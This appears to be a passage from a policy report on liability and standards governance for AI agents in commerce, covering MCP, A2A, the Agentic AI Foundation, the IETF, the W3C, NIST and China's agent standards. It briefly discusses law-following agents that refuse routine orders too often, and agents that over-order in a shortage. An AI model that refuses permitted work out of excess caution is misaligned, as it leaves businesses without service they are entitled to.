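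Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. A legal requirement could force them to offer cover, but using an agent might then be too expensive for small shops. Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, so it doesn't help a victim who can't prove a claim.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

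*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. Such agents would refuse illegal actions even when these served their principals (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025). The argument rests partly on agency law. A human agent who breaks the law on a principal's orders is still accountable, which makes it harder for principals to profit by delegating illegal work. An AI agent with no duty to obey the law would remove that obstacle.

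In the pasta case, the idea could have prevented the injury, because an agent that applied food law would have refused to print the label until somebody confirmed the ingredients. It would help less with the tomato prices, since the suppliers may not have broken any law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the related objection that conduct that is harmless when a person does it can be harmful at the speed and scale of AI. It also notes that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. An agent that was unsure of the law might also refuse too often, and a shop can't wait for legal advice on every routine order.

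### Agents as legal persons

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving some future AI systems, capable ones whose goals conflict with ours, the right to own property, make contracts and bring claims. Without these rights, they argue, humans and such systems would each have reason to attack first, because whoever waited could lose everything. The rights would let them trade, which would give both sides something to lose by fighting. The argument depends on the AI continuing to need what people can offer, and it doesn't apply to the grocer's agent, which has no goals of its own to protect.

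For everyday harm, legal personality could leave victims worse off. If the agent were the only defendant and owned €500, the customer would recover €500 of her €30,000 and the grocer would have escaped liability cheaply. Lawmakers could require the agent to hold more capital or let her sue the grocer as well, but insurance and ordinary liability can achieve the same result without creating a new kind of legal person. Courts would also have to decide whether the legal person was the model, the product or one of its thousands of instances. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws against legal personality for AI.

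### Institutions that answer agents' questions

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield and colleagues object that rules and values fixed in advance can't keep up with a society whose norms change. They propose Model Specification Institutions, which would work roughly like this:

1. A community chooses people by agreed procedures, for example to sit on a citizens' assembly or an expert panel. AI developers don't choose them.
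2. These people write and update a document describing acceptable behaviour.
3. The institution turns the document into examples and scoring models that developers can use to train agents.
4. An agent that is unsure during a task can send the institution a question. A human jury answers, or software predicts what a jury would say, and real juries regularly check such predictions.

In the essay's example, a retailer's agent receives a message from a local official urging it to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. A retailers' association could set up an institution whose members commit their agents to ignoring such pressure. A state could run one that tells agents whether there is a valid court order against a supplier.

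An institution of this kind could have told both agents that an empty allergen field means "unknown". A trade association could do the same more cheaply by making the field compulsory. The proposal is more useful for questions that nobody can anticipate when designing a form, such as whether to keep buying from a supplier that many people accuse of tax evasion.

It also needs a rule about liability. If following the institution's answer protects the grocer from lawsuits, the victim bears the cost of a wrong answer. If it doesn't, small shops have less reason to pay for the service. Two agents may also belong to institutions that give different answers, so the misunderstanding over the salad could happen again. An association of suppliers that wrote the rules for its members' agents could use them to keep prices up.

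### A loss with nobody to sue

A café buys its lettuce from one of the fifteen shops that got none during the frost scare, so it can't serve salads for a weekend and loses €2,000. Reid and colleagues warn of failures between agents that no single organisation's controls can address, and the café's claim for compensation fails for a similar reason.

Under the usual test of causation, a defendant caused a loss only if the loss would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose the café's shop was last in the queue of forty. Even if one of the other grocers had ordered its usual €400 instead of €800, the wholesaler would have run out long before reaching that shop. For the shop to get its own usual €400, 29 of the other 39 grocers would have had to order normally. Each of the others can therefore truthfully say that its order made no difference.

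Courts sometimes relax this test. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman sue makers of a harmful drug without proving which of them had made the pills her mother took, with each maker liable in proportion to its market share. But ordering extra lettuce, unlike selling a harmful drug, isn't a wrong. Courts in many countries also rarely award negligence damages for purely financial losses like the café's. The EU's product directive doesn't help the café either, since only individuals can claim under it and it doesn't cover lost trade on its own.

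The pasta customer could recover damages because she had been physically injured and one business had a clear duty to her. Neither is true of the café, and better logs would only make it clearer that no single grocer caused its loss.

The marketplace could fill this gap with a compensation fund. A levy of 0.5% on €5 million of yearly sales would raise €25,000, enough to cover twelve losses like the café's. Careful traders would pay for careless ones, and the fund would have to decide which customers lost money because of the agents. The levy could at least be higher for businesses whose agents double their orders in a shortage, which would give them a reason to stop.

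## Deciding who controls the shared standards

A compulsory allergen field would probably have kept the pasta customer out of hospital. A grocers' association can add one to its own order form, but if suppliers take orders through an international protocol, the association has to persuade its maintainers to add it. The maintainers have some power over businesses they will never meet, even though MCP and A2A are free and optional.

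### Where the power comes from

Much of the control over a shared standard comes from its defaults. If a blank allergen field means "no allergens" unless a shop changes a setting, most shops will never change it.

Maintainers also decide what counts as official. Suppose the grocers' association writes an A2A extension with separate messages for offers and acceptances. Under the rules in the A2A Protocol documentation, the extension becomes official only if its sponsors show a production-quality implementation and some interest from others, and the steering committee then votes for it. An unofficial extension would work just as well between two agents, but software companies would have less reason to support it.

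Tests and certificates can favour whoever gets them first. In April 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page listed early access to conformance programmes, which check whether software follows a protocol, as a benefit for companies that paid $200,000. The foundation has since dropped early access from its list of benefits. If buyers' agents refused uncertified sellers, a seller certified three months after its rivals could lose a season's trade.

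The operator of a registry, the directory where agents look each other up, can hurt a supplier without banning it, by listing it low. If the registry lists 200 suppliers and buyers' agents contact only a handful, as most models did in Microsoft's simulated market, the order of the list largely determines who gets the business.

### How a worse protocol can win

Suppose the grocer's software can run only one of two protocols. Each supplier that the agent can reach saves the shop €50 a month on the old protocol and €70 on the new one, which prevents more mistakes. Eight of the grocer's ten suppliers use the old protocol and two use the new one, so the monthly savings are

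- old protocol: 8 × €50 = €400
- new protocol: 2 × €70 = €140

The grocer chooses the old protocol, although it would save €700 a month if everyone used the new one. If n of the ten suppliers use the new protocol, it becomes the better choice when

70n > 50(10 − n), or n > 4.17

So the grocer won't adopt the protocol until five suppliers use it. But the suppliers are making the same calculation about their customers, and everyone may wait for everyone else. The value of a protocol to each user depends on how many others use it, which economists call a network effect.

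The example also shows how much the old protocol's maintainers can impose on users without losing them. If the grocer left by itself, it would lose €260 a month, so it would accept a bad default that cost it €250. If it also had to pay €1,200 to rewrite its software, it might accept a default that cost it even more.

The grocer could escape by running both protocols, which is worthwhile if the second costs less than €140 a month to maintain. Or a standards body could get everyone to switch to the better protocol on the same day, but it could also use that power to move the whole trade to a worse one.

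*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) concludes that communication and tool access have largely converged on A2A and MCP, while identity and delegation still have many competing approaches and no clear winner. Edwards runs two companies that work on identity, so he has a commercial interest in identity standards remaining unsettled. If he is right, though, a small business or a regulator would still find it easier to influence how agents prove who they are than to change how they exchange messages.

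### Who decides at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded it in December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation sells membership in tiers:

| Tier | Yearly fee | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (at most eight members) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
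| Gold | $200,000 | A part in electing someone to a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | Working groups and committee nominations |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | None | Participation without a vote |

These fees apply to Linux Foundation members, and other organisations pay more. The Agentic AI Foundation lists eight Platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All eight places are taken, so a ninth company can't buy a guaranteed seat. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reports that it had 305 member organisations by October.

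The board controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects. Its chair, Nalley (2026), explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that the board also appointed a Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, to review proposed projects. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings. Under the Agentic AI Foundation's proposal rules, a project needs votes from more than half of the whole committee, or five out of eight, and then the board's approval. A project doesn't have to come from a member, but the same eight companies hold every committee vote and nearly all the known board seats.

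Until recently, projects also had to be in wide use before they could join the foundation. In *Catch Them Early*, Surtani (2026), the foundation's chief technology officer, acknowledges that a foundation with this rule "only ever admits work that has already won". In September the foundation announced an entry stage for young projects, which need a working implementation and a named maintainer. They get no funding and have twelve months to apply for the next stage.

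### The engineers and the board

The board doesn't write the protocols. When Anthropic donated MCP, Model Context Protocol (2025) announced that each project would keep "full autonomy" over its technical direction. A2A and MCP still have separate steering committees, according to Forkast.

MCP's rules give seats to individuals, not companies. Model Context Protocol explains that this is partly to prevent any organisation from capturing the project. Seats have no term limits. Eight core maintainers steer the specification, and two of them, the lead maintainers, can veto any decision and appoint or remove the others. According to Model Context Protocol, only the lead maintainers can propose a change to these rules. The change then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's legal entity for such projects.

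Both lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) work for Anthropic. Den Delimarsky became the second lead maintainer in April, when an Amazon engineer also became a core maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Another core maintainer is an OpenAI engineer, and OpenAI and Anthropic have developed an MCP extension together. Anthropic's rivals therefore have real influence over MCP, but they can't overrule the two lead maintainers.

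A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* lists eight companies with seats on its committee, each with one vote: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Half of them make a quorum, and most decisions need only a majority of those present, so three companies can decide a question if four attend. An online vote needs five. The committee was due to choose a new way of filling its seats 18 months after the project began, which would be December 2026, though it can pick another date.

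*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes the foundation's structure as one that "no single participant controls". That is a fair description of A2A, where Google has one vote in eight, but it is less accurate for MCP, where Anthropic's employees have a veto. Anthropic may never use that veto for its own benefit, but the rules would allow it.

### How the IETF and the W3C decide

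Two older bodies wrote many of the standards that agents rely on. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains protocols that move data across the internet, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains the formats of web pages.

| | IETF | W3C |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Any individual, with no membership | Staff of paying members and invited experts, while anyone may comment |
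| How a group decides | The chairs judge whether there is rough consensus | The chairs look for substantial support and no sustained objection, and can hold a vote if that fails |
| Where an objector can go | Up through several levels of leadership | To a council that rules on formal objections |
| Proof that a standard works | Two independent implementations for the highest grade of standard | Evidence that developers have implemented it |

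Rough consensus requires a group to address objections rather than decide by majority vote. If an engineer points out that a design leaks passwords, the group has to deal with the problem even if a hundred other members like the design. It doesn't have to satisfy the objector, so one stubborn person can't block the group. In 1992 the internet pioneer David Clark summed up the IETF's attitude as "We reject: kings, presidents and voting". Under MCP's rules, by contrast, the lead maintainers have the title Benevolent Dictators for Life, a common joke in open-source software.

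A standard changes faster when one party has the final say. MCP's maintainers published five versions of its specification between November 2024 and July 2026, while an IETF standard often takes several years. The IETF is also less open in practice than its rules suggest, because following a working group takes many hours and large companies can pay people to do it.

The W3C's fees keep some people out of its working groups. In *Agentic AI Foundation*, an exchange on a W3C mailing list, one participant called the new foundation a "pay for access model", and Joshua Cornejo replied that the W3C charges too, mostly to pay staff. The comparison is partly reasonable, but paying more doesn't get a W3C member a permanent seat on the board.

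A member of a standards body can formally object and still lose. In 2017 the W3C approved a standard for playing copy-protected video in browsers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a member, wanted the standard to come with protection for security researchers against lawsuits, and it forced a vote of the members. The EFF lost the vote 108 to 57, with 20 abstentions, and resigned from the W3C. Still, outsiders could see who had objected and why.

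For now, these bodies mostly work on different problems from those the agent protocols address. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication between them than one might expect. Besides Web Bot Auth, the IETF is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, but it includes no means of enforcing their choices.

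### What the United States has produced

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards. Alongside it, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury (2026), NIST asked companies how attackers could exploit agents and how people should supervise them, and planned listening sessions in April on what was holding back AI in finance, health care and education. A separate NIST centre published the concept paper on agent identity, which led to the design tenets of October.

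All of this is non-binding consultation or guidance, but regulators and large buyers often adopt NIST's recommendations as requirements. A hospital, for example, could make them compulsory for its suppliers by writing them into its purchasing contracts.

NIST, the US government's standards agency, also joined the Agentic AI Foundation in October, as an Associate without a vote. Bloomberg, by contrast, has a guaranteed board seat. Congress could give NIST more authority, but for now the agency has to rely on persuasion.

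### What China's standards specify

China's government took a more direct route. In June 2026 it announced a series of national standards for connecting agents, numbered GB/Z 185-2026. A state standards institute drafted them with companies and universities, including Huawei and Tsinghua University, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Eight National Standards for Agent Interconnection Officially Released* (2026). The newspaper counted eight documents, but the industry ministry lists seven parts:

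| Part | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | The overall architecture |
| 2 | Identity codes for agents |
| 3 | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication |
| 4 | Descriptions of what an agent can do |
| 5 | How agents find each other |
| 6 | Interaction in pairs, groups or a mixture |
| 7 | Calls to outside tools |

The ministry's explanation, which the Shanghai Free-Trade Zone reposted as *AI Enters the "Collaborative Era"* (2026), argues that MCP and A2A have not produced a consensus and don't fully meet industry's needs. The largest difference from these protocols is in how agents are identified. A registration service checks an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code, and issues a credential. The service can later lock, unlock or cancel the account. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

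If the grocer and its suppliers used this system, a registrar could stop a fraudulent supplier's agent across every marketplace that checked codes, which no single marketplace operator can do. It could also stop an honest supplier's agent in all of them by mistake. The ministry explains how locking works but not how an owner could contest a lock. It also isn't clear whether short-lived sub-agents would need their own codes.

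Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* that the framework is meant to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents. In *Seven National Standards for Agent Interconnection Released*, a story for the state news agency Xinhua, Zhao (2026) adds that companies could reuse standard components and bring products to market sooner. These are forecasts, and there is little evidence yet of how many agents have codes.

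The "Z" in the number means the standards are guidance, which companies don't have to follow. But in May three government bodies, including the internet regulator, had called for putting key agent standards into practice. Chinese companies may treat such guidance as more than a suggestion, especially if they sell to the state.

### Would rival standards split the ecosystem?

The companies aren't splitting neatly by country. Huawei helped draft the Chinese standards and is also a Gold member of the foundation, which announced the membership in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Alibaba joined in August (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026), and Ant Group joined in October. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phones' assistant with other apps, and Tencent is using it to connect WeChat to such assistants. These firms have customers on both sides and would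 lose by choosing one.

Differences in message format would be inconvenient but probably wouldn't prevent agents from trading. Suppose the grocer buys garlic from an exporter in Shandong whose agent follows the Chinese standards. A gateway, a program that translates between protocols, could convert the grocer's A2A order into the exporter's format, and one gateway could serve thousands of businesses.

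Identity is harder to translate. The grocer signed its order in the original format, so once the gateway rewrites the message, the signature no longer matches. The gateway can sign the new version, but then the exporter has to trust the gateway instead of the grocer. The exporter's registrar may also refuse to recognise an identity issued by a European provider. Software cannot fix that, because the two registrars, or their governments, would have to agree to accept each other's checks.

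In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to support its own security standard, WAPI. It suspended the requirement the next year after American objections, but many phones later sold in China supported both WAPI and Wi-Fi's usual security. Agents could likewise end up with two sets of credentials. Large exporters would hardly notice the cost, but a small garlic farm might get only the domestic set and so sell only to buyers at home.

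### Should governments build the infrastructure?

Alan Chan, lead author of *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, doubts that governments need to build much of this infrastructure. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, an article for the Centre for the Governance of AI, he argues that developers have a reason to build spending limits, undo functions and communication protocols because customers prefer agents that they can control and that can deal with other agents. MCP and A2A support this argument, since private companies created both without being told to.

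The incentive is weaker for systemic risk, because few people choose an agent for its effect on everyone else. Suppose a warning system for lettuce surges would cost €20,000 a year and save each of forty grocers €1,000. Together they would save €40,000, but no grocer would pay €20,000 to save €1,000, and each would prefer that the others paid. An association could charge each grocer €500. But if the warnings also helped shops that hadn't joined, members would start to leave, and only a government could make everyone contribute.

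Chan finds one task that clearly needs government, which is providing a way to check that any official ID an agent shows is genuine. He recommends that governments monitor security, neutrality between agents, the ability of rival systems to work together, and systemic risk, but hold off on major intervention in these areas. He notes that governments may lack the skill to build such infrastructure, and that people may avoid using it for fear of surveillance.

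The network effect is the best argument against waiting. By the time a regulator can prove that a protocol favours its owner's agents, most businesses may be using it, and the grocer would not switch to another until five of its ten suppliers had. Surtani similarly says of his own foundation that neutral governance is much easier to set up early than to add later. In Chan's own examples, governments also acted late. The United States standardised circuit breakers only after the crash of 1987, and created a council to watch for financial risks only after the crisis of 2008.

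India's instant payment system, UPI, is a test of public provision. It belongs to a non-profit company set up by the central bank and the country's banks, and any approved app can connect to it. Public ownership didn't prevent concentration, as two private apps handled about four-fifths of payments in 2025. But customers of any app can pay customers of any other, so people can leave either of the big two and still pay the same people.

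Chan is probably right about message formats, which companies are already building and revising faster than a ministry could. His case is weaker for registries and identity checks, because whoever runs them can shut a business out. Governments could regulate these systems without running them. Before one registry dominates, they could require registries to explain their rankings, accept identities from several providers and let suppliers take their records elsewhere.

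### Who is missing

The grocer could join the Agentic AI Foundation for $10,000 a year, the price for a firm with fewer than 100 employees that doesn't yet belong to the Linux Foundation. That is roughly two weeks of the shop's stock budget, and the fee wouldn't include a board seat. The grocer can propose changes to MCP without joining, but someone there would have to write the proposal and defend it against full-time engineers.

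Consumer groups can join free as Associates, but without a vote. People who are affected by agents but don't use them, such as the customer with the nut allergy or the volunteers who cleaned up the German wiki, have no obvious representative. The foundation took one step towards a wider membership when the Gates Foundation joined as a Gold member, which Agentic AI Foundation (2026) said would bring in the needs of underserved communities. A philanthropy can pay for research and raise problems that a software company would miss, but those communities didn't choose it and can't dismiss it.

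Trade associations are probably the most realistic way for small firms to influence the standards. If forty grocers each paid €500, their association could spend €20,000 on a part-time engineer to follow the working groups and warn the grocers of a bad default before it became permanent.

### Judging a standards body

The association's engineer can judge whether participation is open by looking at whose proposals succeed as well as who may attend. If outsiders file 40% of the proposals but account for 5% of those adopted, their proposals may be poor, or insiders may be settling decisions among themselves. Published reasons for each refusal would help the engineer tell which. MCP's maintainers must record their decisions and the discussion behind them, but they do so on a chat server for maintainers, where an outsider may struggle to follow them.

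Limiting how many seats one company's employees can hold is a more practical way to handle conflicts of interest than asking people to step aside whenever a decision affects their employer, which wouldn't work because nearly every decision about a protocol does. The IETF allows no more than two people from one employer among the ten voting members of the committee that selects its leaders. MCP has no such limit, and at least three of its eight core maintainers have worked at Anthropic this year.

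An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision. The IETF handles appeals this way. At MCP, the lead maintainers make the final decision on technical questions, although under the rules they should explain their reasons publicly. A project that the foundation rejects can reapply after three months if it has made progress, but the same committee reviews the new application.

Conformance tests should be public, and everyone should get them on the same day. The A2A Protocol project publishes its test kit and an inspection tool, so a supplier can check its own agent without asking a competitor for permission. The tests should also cover awkward cases such as missing data, because an agent that passes every test of message format can still treat a blank allergen field as "none".

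Finally, businesses need to be able to leave a standard. MCP's licence lets anyone copy the specification and develop a separate version, known as a fork. If the grocer moved to a fork of the old protocol that kept the same messages, it could still reach all eight suppliers and would lose no money from lost connections, whereas moving alone to the new protocol would cost it €260 a month. The original maintainers could make leaving more expensive by changing their messages, and a registry could do so by refusing to list the fork's users. The grocer can test how easily it could leave by moving one supplier's orders to different software for a week and checking whether its credentials, order history and registry listing still work.
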